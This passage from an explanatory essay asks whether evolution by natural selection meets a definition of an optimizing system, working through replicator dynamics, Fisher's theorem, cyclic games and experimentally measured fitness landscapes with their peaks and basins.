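In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Szostak estimated how rare working proteins are. They made 6 trillion proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids attached to the RNA that encoded it, and looked for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They passed the proteins over a column carrying ATP, kept those that stuck, copied them using the attached RNA and repeated the process. This left four new ATP-binding proteins, which appeared unrelated to each other or to any known protein.

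Four in 6 trillion is one in 1.5 trillion, or about 40 bits. But Szostak himself puts the frequency at around one in 10¹¹, or about 36.5 bits, in *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. The two figures are compatible if the experiment lost most of the proteins that worked. At one in 10¹¹, the library would have held about sixty ATP binders, and the researchers recovered four. Losses on that scale are plausible because a protein that failed to stick in an early round, when there were few copies of it, was lost permanently.

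Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, links the estimate to the 6.2 percent of the library that bound ATP after eight rounds of selection. That percentage can't give the original frequency on its own, since each round had already made the binders more common. Her more serious caveat is that the proteins at that stage seem to have used their attached RNA to help hold the ATP, so 10¹¹ random proteins without RNA might not include a single one that works. If the true frequency is ten times lower, the target is 3.3 bits smaller. The estimate rests on only four finds, and another library of the same size could easily have yielded as few as one or as many as ten, but either would change the score by at most two bits.

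A chain of 80 amino acids has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* points out that even a library of 10¹³ samples these extremely sparsely. Such a library can still be used to estimate the fraction of sequences that work, just as an opinion poll works without asking everyone. But it is too sparse to show how the working sequences are arranged relative to each other, and therefore whether a population could get from one to another by small steps.

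If the fraction is right, about 10⁹³ different sequences bind ATP, though they make up a tiny share of the space. A target of one exact sequence would be about 346 bits small instead of 36.5. RNA shows a similar gap. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* puts the frequency of some working ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up reactions, at around one in 10¹² or 10¹³, which is 40 to 43 bits. Specifying every letter of an RNA molecule 100 letters long would take 200 bits. Many sequences fold into the same working structure, so evolution may be able to reach a function even when the chance of reaching any particular sequence looks hopelessly small.

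Natural populations, however, rarely start from random proteins. A stretch of DNA that has never encoded anything may roughly resemble Keefe and Szostak's library, so 36.5 bits is a reasonable first guess for it. But cells already have many proteins that bind ATP, and new genes often arise when a cell accidentally copies an old one. If a cell copies the gene for an ATP-binding protein intact, the new gene's protein is in the target set from the start, so the score is zero.

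## Selection on its own in a constant environment

The simplest place to look for a pull towards a target is a model in which only selection acts on a population. Mathematicians assume that the population is infinitely large, so that chance averages out, that no new mutations arise and that the environment never changes. Real populations are finite and subject to drift. But if selection produced no attractor even in this model, it would be hard to see where one could come from.

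### The replicator equation

Suppose the population consists of several types, and that offspring always belong to their parent's type. Write xᵢ for the share of type i, fᵢ for its fitness, here a growth rate, and f̄ for the average fitness of the population. The standard model, the replicator equation, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type that does better than average becomes more common, at a speed that depends on how much better it does and how common it already is, while a type that does worse becomes less common. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation includes copying but no mutation. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that shares can change smoothly like this only in an infinite population, unless they are treated as averages over many populations.

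If each type's fitness is a fixed number, the fittest type present always takes over, whatever the starting mixture. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) show this in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* by following the ratio between two types. This ratio changes exponentially at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness, so the ratio of any other type to the fittest shrinks towards zero.

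They also work out what happens to mean fitness. Its rate of change is the sum, over all types, of fᵢ times the rate at which that type's share changes. Substituting the replicator equation gives

df̄/dt = Σxᵢfᵢ² − f̄².

The right-hand side is the variance of fitness, which measures how much the types differ. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit.

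A Lyapunov function is a quantity that only rises until the system comes to rest. The depth of the ball in the valley below the ridge is one example. When mean fitness is a Lyapunov function, the population cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier mixture would require mean fitness to fall back to its earlier value.

However, having a Lyapunov function is weak evidence of a goal. *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes* (2019) cites a theorem that every continuous process of this general kind has one, if the function is allowed to stay constant wherever the system cycles. Mean fitness is more informative because biologists can measure it without first studying where the system goes.

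### An allele with a 1 percent advantage

Suppose bacteria with allele A grow 1 percent faster per generation than bacteria with allele a, and A starts at 1 percent of the population. For A to reach 99 percent, the ratio of A to a has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. The ratio grows by about 1 percent per generation, so this takes ln(9,801)/0.01 ≈ 920 generations.

A spreads slowly both when it is rare and when it is nearly universal. At 1 percent, it gains only about 0.01 percentage points per generation, because few bacteria carry it, compared with 0.25 points at 50 percent. It takes about 460 generations to go from 1 percent to 50 percent, and about another 460 to reach 99 percent.

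If the target is a population in which at least 95 percent of the bacteria carry A, this population reaches it after about 750 generations. If only one bacterium in a million carries A at the start, it takes about 1,680 generations, so making A ten thousand times rarer at the start little more than doubles the time. If an experimenter later adds enough bacteria with allele a to reduce A from 99 percent to 50, the population returns to 99 percent in 460 generations, and it will do so each time she repeats this. The population can recover from any state except one with no A.

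The example therefore meets all four conditions if the time span is long enough. For bacteria that divide once an hour, 920 generations take 38 days, but for a species with a 25-year generation they take 23,000 years. The assumption that the environment stays constant is much harder to believe over the longer period.

### A rim at one third

Animals and most plants carry two copies of each gene, which can create a second basin. Suppose that organisms with two copies of A have a fitness of 1, those with two copies of a have 0.95, and those with one of each have 0.9, and that mates pair at random. If p is the frequency of A, a copy of A is paired with another A with probability p, so the average fitness of its carriers is 0.9 + 0.1p. For a copy of a, the average is 0.95 − 0.05p. The two are equal when p is one third.

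When A's frequency is above one third, A does better and spreads to the whole population. Below that threshold, it does worse and disappears. A population that starts with A at 30 percent therefore ends with a mean fitness of 0.95, although 1 was possible. Its mean fitness still never falls, because mean fitness is lowest at the threshold, at about 0.933, and rises on both sides. Sigmund (2011) derives the general formula for such a threshold in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

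The chance that a population starts in the better basin depends on which starting frequencies are plausible. If all are equally likely, two thirds of populations end with A. But a new allele arises as a single copy, so in a large population a new A starts far below one third, in the basin of a. Some outside event, such as the arrival of many immigrants with A, would have to raise its frequency above that threshold.

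Bratus and colleagues describe a model with as many basins of attraction as there are types. Each type's growth rate is a constant multiplied by its own share of the population, as when individuals need others of their kind to reproduce. The type with the largest product of constant and starting share takes over. With constants of 1, 2 and 3 and starting shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the products are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, so the type with the lowest constant wins because of its large starting share. Mean fitness rises from 0.6 to 1, although it would be 3 in a population of only the third type. Nearly every starting point leads to one of the end states, but counting them all as the target weakens the claim that this is an optimizing system, as it does with the two square roots in Flint's program.

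### When mean fitness falls

Mean fitness behaves this well only under narrow conditions, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016) lists in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Fitness must depend on a single gene and not on how common each type is, mates must pair at random, and types may differ only in survival. Birch also distinguishes the claim that populations come to rest only where mean fitness is at a maximum from the claim that selection always moves them towards higher mean fitness. The image of a landscape tends to merge these claims, and neither is guaranteed if any of the conditions fails.

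In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran published a model with two genes in which mean fitness decreases and the population settles far from any fitness peak. This happens because parents pass on their genes in new combinations, so a gene that helped the parent may harm the offspring.

An invented example shows how this can lower mean fitness. Suppose that organisms carry one copy of each of two genes, and that the combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have 0.8. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If the organisms mate at random and each child takes each gene from either parent with equal chance, a quarter of the children are mismatched, and mean fitness drops to 0.95. In the next generation it is about 0.93, although neither the environment nor the fitness of any combination has changed. The drop would be smaller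 if the genes were closer together on a chromosome, and mean fitness would stay at 1 if children always inherited them as a pair.

When fitness depends on how common each type is, a defender of fitness maximization can no longer reply that selection was working in the right direction all along, removing mismatched organisms while mating kept producing them. Sigmund describes a game in which each of two players can give the other 15 units by giving up 5. Two givers gain 10 each, and two non-givers gain nothing. When a giver meets a non-giver, the giver loses 5 and the non-giver gains 15.

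Suppose these gains and losses are in fitness and giving is heritable. If c is the share of givers, the average giver gets 15c − 5 and the average non-giver gets 15c. Non-givers are always 5 ahead, so they take over. Mean fitness is 10c, so in a population that starts with almost all givers, selection alone lowers it from nearly 10 to 0.

Yet a population consisting only of non-givers is an attractor. Every mixture that contains any non-givers evolves toward it, and if someone reintroduces givers, they die out again. The evolving population therefore meets Flint's definition even though its mean fitness falls throughout. So models that refute the idea that selection maximizes fitness do not by themselves refute the idea that an evolving population is an optimizing system.

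An attractor can also be a mixture of types. In the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price devised to explain why animals often fight with restraint, Hawks fight until one is injured and Doves flee as soon as a fight turns rough. If winning adds 1 to fitness and a serious injury subtracts 4, the population settles at one Hawk to three Doves from any starting mixture of the two. Its mean fitness is then 0.375, compared with 0.5 in an all-Dove population. But an all-Dove population would not last, because Hawks would invade it.

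### Two readings of Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. If the theorem is taken to describe the total change in mean fitness, it is the same as the variance result for fixed fitnesses, and the game of givers and non-givers shows that it does not hold in general.

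In 1972 Price proposed another reading, in which the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if the average effect of each allele on fitness had stayed the same. In the game, that part is a gain of 25c(1 − c), which equals the variance of fitness. Price's reading leaves out a loss of 75c(1 − c), which occurs because everyone's fitness drops as givers become rarer. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 50c(1 − c).

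*Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (Frank 2009) attributes the gain to natural selection and the loss to a change in the environment. Birch rejects this division because selection made the givers rare, so the loss is as much an effect of selection as the gain is. If the environment is defined to include the mixture of types, selection "in a constant environment" cannot occur in such cases, because selection changes the mixture. Birch is right for the purpose of testing Flint's definition, because where a population ends up depends on the total change.

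Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves a modified version of the theorem that drops the claim that fitness rises. The variance of fitness equals the speed at which the mixture of types changes, using a measure of speed from information theory. This holds for the game too. A high variance means that the population is changing fast, but the change may not be an improvement.

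### The lazy river and the lizards

If fitness can fall, a population might also cycle through the same states. On LessWrong, Stephen Fowler used this possibility to argue that evolution differs from other processes called optimizers. He used a definition from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which an optimizer searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Fowler objected that evolution has no explicit objective and is not a separate system acting on something else. Neither objection counts against Flint's definition, which requires no objective and no such separation. His third objection is more relevant here.

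Fowler argued that evolution is not "conservative" in the sense used in physics. A field of forces is conservative if it is the slope of some underlying height, so that one can rank all positions from high to low. A ball on a range of hills, with plenty of friction, rolls down and stops. Fowler contrasted this with a lazy river, a theme park ride in which underwater fans push water round a level loop. A ball in it drifts round for ever, so no ranking of positions could have the water always pushing it from higher to lower.

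Fowler's biological example was the side-blotched lizard, whose males have several throat colours, each becoming common in turn. *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) describes the mating strategies involved. Some males guard several females, some guard a single female closely, and some hold no females but sneak matings with those that other males leave unguarded. Sneakers do well against males with several females to watch and badly against close guards. Males that hold several females do better than close guards when sneakers are rare. Fowler concluded that what evolution heads for depends on its current state and so cannot be a fixed objective.

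The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that he couldn't see what followed from this. People who compare evolution with AI training usually have in mind traits such as the human drives for love and friendship, which he took to be stable, so cycles elsewhere don't affect the comparison. He also pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent and the best way to play changed at every step, but hardly anyone would deny that its training was optimization. Fowler said this example made him substantially less confident in his argument. Another reply mentioned a kind of AI training that pits two networks against each other and can get stuck in a loop, so cycles are not unique to evolution.

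Another commenter suggested that evolution is a local optimizer, for a given population in a slowly changing environment, and cited horseshoe crabs and other "living fossils" that have reached stable forms. This fits the results for fixed fitnesses, but the horseshoe crab, like the water in a capped bottle, may never have had to return to its stable state from a different one.

Being conservative is a different requirement from settling down. Water draining from a bath swirls instead of running straight down a slope, but it still ends up in the plughole. According to *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), selection with fixed fitnesses does climb a slope, provided that distances between mixtures of types are measured in the information-theoretic way that Baez uses. When types compete in a circle, there may be no slope to climb, and we have to work out what the population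 does after a disturbance.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Sigmund's analysis of the game gives a precise answer. In each contest the winner gains a and the loser loses b, and nothing happens when two of a kind meet. He follows the product V of the three shares, which is largest, at 1/27, when each type makes up a third of the population, and zero when any type is missing. Under the replicator equation,

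dV/dt = ½V(a − b)[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²].

The squares cannot be negative, so the sign of a − b decides whether V rises or falls.

If a is greater than b, V rises until the three types are equally common. The population spirals in to this equal mixture from any start that includes all three types, and does so again after a disturbance. The equal mixture is a small target with a broad basin, so the population meets Flint's definition even though it circles on the way. V is a Lyapunov function here, but mean fitness is not, because when a is only slightly greater than b, mean fitness falls during parts of every turn, even though it is highest at the equal mixture.

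If a equals b, V never changes, and the population follows a closed orbit around the equal mixture. Suppose the population is at 50, 30 and 20 percent, where V is 0.030, and a disturbance shifts it to 60, 20 and 20 percent, where V is 0.024. It then stays on the orbit where V is 0.024 and, like Flint's satellite, does not return to its original orbit. Each type's share averages one third over a full turn of any orbit, but the population never converges on the equal mixture.

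If b is greater than a, the population spirals outwards. It comes to consist almost entirely of one type, stays that way for a long time, and then changes quickly to the type that beats it. Each stay is longer than the one before, by a factor that approaches b/a. Hofbauer and Sigmund plot an example with a gain of 0.55 and a loss of 1, for which the factor is about 1.8. In a finite population one type soon dies out, and one of the remaining two beats the other.

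An outward spiral meets the definition if the target is the set of mixtures in which at least one type is below 1 percent. This set makes up about 6 percent of all possible mixtures, and every population that starts with all three types, except one exactly at the equal mixture, eventually enters it and stays there. The spiral fails the definition if the target is the equal mixture, which the population moves away from, or the set of mixtures with one type above 95 percent, which it keeps entering and leaving. Only closed orbits leave the population with no smaller set to gather in, and they require a to equal b exactly. When the three contests have different stakes, closed orbits require the product of the three gains to equal the product of the three losses, which would be a remarkable coincidence in nature.

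Hofbauer and Sigmund add that with three types whose fitness depends on their shares in this simple way, the replicator equation never has a limit cycle, a loop that a population returns to after a disturbance. With four types it can have one, and simulations also show chaotic attractors. *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle* (2023) obtains a limit cycle with only three types by making fitness depend on the shares in a more complicated way. A population on a limit cycle would meet Flint's definition, with the loop as its target.

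Sigmund thinks all three types of lizard coexist stably. If he is right, Fowler's example satisfies Flint's definition, with the mixture of types as the target. The colours could still keep taking turns being the most common, because new disturbances can restart a spiral before it has died away. A field study covering only a few cycles could hardly distinguish a slow inward spiral from a closed orbit. Sigmund contrasts the lizards with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One makes a poison and is immune to it, one is immune but makes no poison, and one neither makes the poison nor is immune to it. He says selection leaves only one of these strains.

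### A target that splits the population

Selection can also move a population towards a trait value and then split it in two there. For example, birds might live on an island where medium-sized seeds are the most common but have beaks too small for them. Birds with slightly larger beaks eat better, so beaks grow over the generations until most are medium-sized. The birds then compete for the same seeds, which run short. If competition between birds with similar beaks is strong enough, a bird whose beak is a little larger or smaller than the rest has more to eat and leaves more young. The population then separates into a large-beaked group and a small-beaked one. In a sexual species, the groups would also have to stop interbreeding, since mixed pairs would keep producing young with medium beaks.

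Stefan Geritz and colleagues analysed such evolutionary branching points in 1998, and Birch stresses how badly they fit the picture of a landscape with peaks. Selection moves the population toward the branching point from either side, so the point is stable in the ordinary sense. But once the population is there, the common type is less fit than any slightly different one. The population is then at the bottom of a fitness valley, and it stays there only until suitable mutants appear.

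Whether this counts as reaching a target depends on what a biologist measures. If the two groups are equally large and equally far from the middle, the average beak is still medium-sized after the split, so a biologist who recorded only the average would conclude that the population had settled. Measuring every bird would show that hardly any medium beaks are left. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the population has achieved the target of medium beaks without fixing it.

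Peter Hammerstein (1996) compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. At a temporary stop, genetic details hold the population in place. In regions with malaria, for example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist the disease, while those with two copies have severe anaemia. Selection keeps the allele common, but children can inherit two copies or none, so no generation consists only of people with the best combination. A mutation that put both versions of the gene on the same chromosome could in principle remove this constraint. At the last stop, no possible mutant does better, given what the rest of the population is doing. This last stop is a target for selection even where mean fitness is not at its maximum, but Birch notes that the population reaches it only if its genes can change enough and the environment stays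 the same for long enough. Rivals that evolve, such as parasites and predators, change the target before the population reaches it.

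## Measured fitness landscapes and the size of their basins

When Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, he worried that real landscapes might have an enormous number of peaks, most of them low, and that populations would get stuck on the low ones. For almost eighty years hardly anyone could check. Laboratories can now make nearly every variant of a short stretch of DNA or protein and measure how well each one performs, so researchers can count the peaks and estimate how many starting points lead to them. These landscapes cover only the sequences of single proteins and short pieces of DNA. The studies measured performance in the laboratory but simulated the evolving populations on computers.

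### Making the map

GB1 is a part of a protein from *Streptococcus* bacteria that binds antibodies. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, chose four of its 56 positions. Any of the 20 amino acids can occupy each position, which gives 20⁴, or 160,000, variants. They mapped them as follows:

1. They made DNA for all the variants in one mixture and sequenced it to find each variant's share.
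2. They produced the proteins, each attached to the RNA that encoded it, as Keefe and Szostak had done with random proteins.
3. They exposed the proteins to antibody fragments and kept the ones that bound.
4. They sequenced what was left to find each variant's new share.
5. They divided the growth in each variant's share by the growth in the natural form's share.

If a variant's share triples while the natural form's share rises by half, the variant's fitness is 2. About 7 percent of the variants were too rare at the start to measure, so a statistical model estimated their fitness. If changing one amino acid counts as one mutation, GB1 has 30 peaks, and 15 of them are fitter than the natural form.

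*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) maps part of a gene inside living bacteria. *Escherichia coli* needs the gene, *folA*, to make an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers varied nine DNA letters at a site where resistance mutations often arise, giving 4⁹ (262,144) variants. Most of these ruin the enzyme, so the bacteria also carried a substitute, which the researchers switched on while preparing the mixture of variants and left off during the test. They grew six cultures for 14 hours in a dose of trimethoprim too low to kill all the bacteria, and compared each variant's share of the population before and after.

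The experiment gave a fitness value for 99.7 percent of the variants, and 93 percent of those barely worked. Removing the ones whose neighbours all barely worked too left a connected map of 135,178 variants with 514 peaks. Most of the peaks (408) are less fit than the natural form, but 74 are much fitter, with at least a hundred times its resistance to the drug.

The other maps cover binding sites, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to control a nearby gene. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) studied TetR, a protein that switches off genes for tetracycline resistance. They placed its binding site next to a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so cells glow less brightly when TetR binds more strongly. They varied eight letters of the site, sorted the cells into 13 bins by brightness,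 and worked out each variant's binding strength from the bins where it appeared. Of the 65,536 possible variants, 17,765 passed the quality checks and formed one connected map. It has 2,092 peaks, only 58 of which bind TetR more strongly than the natural site does.

The same team used this method on CRP, Fis and IHF, three proteins that each help to control many *E. coli* genes. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) report more than 2,000 peaks for each protein, almost as many as there would be if the measured strengths were assigned at random.

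### Two meanings of "basin"

Biologists who study these maps usually define a peak's basin as all the variants that can reach it by an uphill path, a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. In Flint's definition, and in the mathematics of attractors, the basin is the set of starting states from which the system actually goes to the target. The difference matters because a variant can have uphill paths to dozens of peaks, while a population that starts there ends up on one.

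Suppose a site has two letters, each either A or G. AA and GG have a fitness of 1, AG has 2 and GA has 3, so AG and GA are both peaks. A single mutation can take a population from AA or GG uphill to either peak. If the fittest available mutant always takes over, as tends to happen in a large population where several mutants compete at once, every population that starts at AA or GG ends at GA, and AG's basin contains only AG itself. If a mutant's chance of taking over is instead proportional to the fitness it adds, a third of those populations end at AG.

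We can call the variants with an uphill path to a peak its uphill set, and keep "basin" for the variants from which a population does reach the peak. Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011) make the same distinction in *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, explaining that they count uphill paths without asking how likely a population is to find them. An uphill set depends only on the landscape, but a basin also depends on how the population moves across it.

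On the GB1 map, 93 percent of the variants have uphill paths to all 15 high peaks, so each peak's uphill set covers at least 93 percent of the map. When Wu and colleagues assumed that the fittest mutant always wins, the 15 basins together covered 99 percent of the variants, an average of about 7 percent each. The table gives both figures for each landscape. A high peak is fitter, or binds more strongly, than the natural form, except that for *folA* the term covers only the 74 much fitter peaks.

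| Landscape | Variants on the map | Peaks | High peaks | Uphill set of a typical high peak | Simulated populations ending on any high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB1 | 160,000 | 30 | 15 | at least 93% | 99% |
| *folA* | 135,178 | 514 | 74 | 69% | 76.5% |
| TetR site | 17,765 | 2,092 | 58 | 8% | 20% |
| CRP site | 31,975 | 2,154 | 61 | 32% | 10% |
| Fis site | 43,222 | 2,312 | 172 | 35% | 15% |
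| IHF site | 41,325 | 2,453 | 199 | 28% | 13% |

The typical uphill set is the median for *folA* and TetR and the mean for CRP, Fis and IHF. The size of the set varies greatly between peaks. On the TetR map, one high peak has an uphill path from a single variant, and another has uphill paths from 8,231 of the 15,673 non-peak variants (52.5 percent). The second peak's basin does not cover half the map, however, because only a fifth of the simulated populations ended on any of the 58 high peaks.

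CRP has the widest gap between the two measures. About a third of the variants have an uphill path to a typical high peak, but only a tenth of the populations reach any of the 61 high peaks, an average of about 0.16 percent per peak. Most populations that could have climbed to a high peak took early steps that led them to a low one, where they stopped.

### One peak or any high peak

If the target is one particular peak, evolution on these landscapes does not meet Flint's definition. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated populations from each of 1,000 starting variants. Populations that began from the same variant ended on a median of 31 different high peaks, and on average 36 percent of them ended on the most common peak for that variant. Over the whole map, about 1 percent of all populations end on the average high peak. If a disturbance moved a population to a random variant, the population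 would be unlikely to return to the peak it had left.

The conclusion about *folA* changes if the target is the set of all 74 high peaks. That set contains about one variant in 1,800, which is 10.8 bits of functional information, and roughly three in four populations reach it from a random start. In a more detailed simulation that followed whole populations for 100,000 generations, 73 percent reached a high peak, half of them within 4,870 generations. A population moved to a random variant would return to the set about as often. In GB1, an even larger share of variants, 99 percent, lead to a smaller target, about one variant in 10,700.

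The high *folA* peaks all have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the middle of the three positions. In 78 percent of the successful simulations, the population acquired one of these first and then improved the other two positions. Describing the end state as "aspartate or glutamate in the middle, and high resistance" makes evolution look fairly predictable, but the exact sequence is largely a matter of chance.

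For the binding sites, even the set of all high peaks is a doubtful target, since 80 to 90 percent of the populations miss it. Selection still brings populations there more often than chance, though the size of the effect depends on the baseline. High peaks make up 2.8 percent of all CRP peaks, and 10 percent of the populations end on them, which is 3.6 times their share. On landscapes with shuffled heights, only about a third as many populations end on high peaks. Without selection, a population would not stop on peaks at all. If it wandered evenly over the map, it would be on one of the 61 high peaks 0.2 percent of the time, and against that baseline selection raises the chance about fiftyfold.

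The gaps in the data may explain part of the difference between the binding sites and the other two landscapes. On a map with random heights and all 24 neighbours of every variant present, 4 percent of variants would be peaks. The TetR map has only about a third of each variant's neighbours, and when Westmann and colleagues shuffled its heights, about 15 percent of the variants were peaks. They argue that the gaps cause little bias because strong and weak binders are missing about equally often. But even random gaps create false peaks, because a variant's fitter neighbour may be missing, and they close off uphill paths. A complete map could therefore show more populations reaching a high peak.

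### Ways round a valley

A population gets stuck when two mutations are each harmful alone but helpful together, because selection removes the first before the second can arise. Small populations sometimes escape by genetic drift. Wu and colleagues found many such traps at four positions in GB1. They chose these positions because mutations there interact strongly. Four mutations separate the natural form from one very fit variant, and only one of their 24 possible orders increases fitness at every step.

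Two kinds of detour can get round a trap. A position can change to a third amino acid first and then to the one that works, or a mutation somewhere else can make the crossing possible and then revert. Wu and colleagues sampled about 20,000 traps and found that more than 40 percent had a detour of the first kind. When they allowed only direct paths, 34 percent of the variants had uphill paths to all 15 high peaks, compared with 93 percent when they allowed detours. Having 76 neighbours for each GB1 variant probably helps, although many of those changes need more than one DNA mutation in a real gene. Detours matter much less in *folA*, where the shortest uphill path to a high peak is on average less than one mutation longer than the most direct route.

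Franke and colleagues explain why longer sequences may offer more uphill paths to the highest peak. If n mutations separate a starting variant from that peak, they can occur in n! orders, giving n! possible paths. On a landscape with completely random heights, each path has a 1 in n! chance of rising at every step, so the average number of uphill paths is one, however large n is. Most landscapes of short sequences have none, and a few have many. But if fitness tends to increase even slightly towards the peak, the expected number of uphill paths grows without limit as n grows.

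They tested this with eight mutations in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*, using fitness measurements for 186 of the 256 combinations and treating the rest as lethal. As the number of mutations increased, so did the average number of orders in which they could accumulate with fitness rising at every step, as expected on a landscape that rises unevenly towards its peak. This supports Ronald Fisher's view that extra dimensions provide more routes uphill over Wright's view that they trap populations on lower peaks.

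However, the number of uphill paths can grow with distance from the peak while their share of all paths shrinks. Among the shortest paths on the *folA* map, 86 percent go uphill all the way when the peak is two mutations away, 21 percent when it is five away, and 1 percent when it is nine away. Nothing directs a population to the paths that go uphill all the way, so it may not take one even when there are many.

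### Climbing without arriving

Simulated *folA* populations needed five or six mutations to reach a peak. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes reaching a peak takes an impractically large number of steps, even if there is only one peak.

A small example shows how a climb can be so long. Take three sites that can each be 0 or 1, and let fitness increase in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, so the only peak is 100. A population at 000 is one mutation away from it. But if the population always happens to take the smallest available improvement, it goes through all eight genotypes, and after two steps it is three mutations from the peak. With 20 sites, the same construction gives a climb of 1,048,575 steps to a peak that was one mutation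 away at the start. At roughly a thousand generations per step, about the pace of the *folA* simulations, that would take about a billion generations.

A real population would soon find a short cut, because selection favours large improvements. Kaznatcheev's result is stronger because the climb on his landscapes remains exponentially long even when the fittest mutant always wins. He also showed that when each site interacts with just two others, there are landscapes on which no evolutionary process could reliably find even a low peak in a reasonable time. This second result relies on a widely accepted but unproved conjecture in computer science.

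Both results show that such landscapes can exist, but not that they are common in nature. The measured maps can't show how common they are, because none covers more than twelve DNA letters, and exponential growth has little effect over so short a length. But if a whole genome evolves on a hard landscape, its fitness could keep rising for as long as life lasts without the population reaching a peak. The population would tend towards the peak only in the sense that the Johns Hopkins researcher's billiard balls tend towards the pockets. It would still fail the condition of arriving within a stated time, and until it arrived, its genotype could move away from the target while its fitness rose.

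### From a few letters to a whole organism

The share of successful populations depends on where they start, and most simulated populations started from variants that hardly any natural population would have. About 87 percent of the variants on the *folA* map barely work, and the bacteria carrying them survived the preparation only because of the substitute enzyme. A wild population would more plausibly start from a working gene. But the simulations also left out about 127,000 variants that were not connected to the map. If all of those counted as failures, the *folA* success rate would fall from 76.5 percent to about 39 percent across all possible sequences.

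Most of the maps also measure a stand-in for fitness. The GB1 experiment used no cells, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that its scores predict how well a bacterium would do. The binding-site simulations assume that the strongest binding is best. Westmann and colleagues point out that this is most likely true where tetracycline appears only rarely. If the drug is always present, the bacteria need the resistance genes switched on, and very tight binding may be a handicap. Li and colleagues note that a variant that works in a simplified laboratory system may be unreachable or at a disadvantage in nature.

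Measuring fitness in a single laboratory environment also misses differences between peaks. All the high *folA* peaks resist ordinary trimethoprim, but only some protect against a chemically modified form of it. If a doctor switched drugs, populations on different high peaks would evolve in different directions. The set of high peaks is therefore a target only while the environment stays the same.

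The largest limitation of these experiments is that they cover a short stretch of sequence rather than a whole genome. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million DNA letters, and even if no change to nine of them can improve a variant, a change to one of the others may well do so. Papkou and colleagues found that changing the genetic background of their strain made little difference to the relative fitness of their variants, which suggests that the measured heights of the peaks are fairly dependable. But a peak in the measured landscape may still be a slope in the full one. Wu and colleagues think it plausible that a large protein would never be trapped, in which case a population could keep evolving past the peaks where these experiments suggest it would stop.

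## Genetic drift as a constant disturbance

An infinitely large population that reached a fitness peak would stay there. Real populations are finite, so chance shifts their allele frequencies in every generation, even after they reach a peak. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* compares the two cases in a model with selection and mutation. With infinitely many organisms, an allele's frequency settles at the same value wherever it starts. In a finite population with weak selection and rare mutation, the frequency never settles. In the plotted example, it spends most of its time near 0 or 1, where one type has almost taken over.

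Drift therefore disturbs a population constantly, but the third condition for an evolving population requires the population to stay close to its target. Most of the evidence on whether populations can do this concerns genotypes, though some concerns a single trait, the mutation rate.

### The chance that a new mutation takes over

Biologists say that a mutation fixes when it spreads to every member of a population. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, built on results by Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Wright to work out how likely this is. For a single new mutant among N organisms with one copy of each gene, *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the probability as

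u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where s is the mutant's relative advantage, 0.01 for 1 percent and negative for a harmful mutation. A mutation with no effect has the same chance as every other copy, 1/N.

| Population size | No effect on fitness | 1 percent advantage | 1 percent disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 4 in 100 billion |

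In a population of ten organisms, selection barely changes a mutation's odds of fixing. In a population of a thousand, the helpful mutation is twenty times as likely to fix as a neutral one, and the harmful one practically never fixes. Even then, the helpful mutation dies out 98 times in 100, because it starts as a single copy and its first few carriers may be unlucky.

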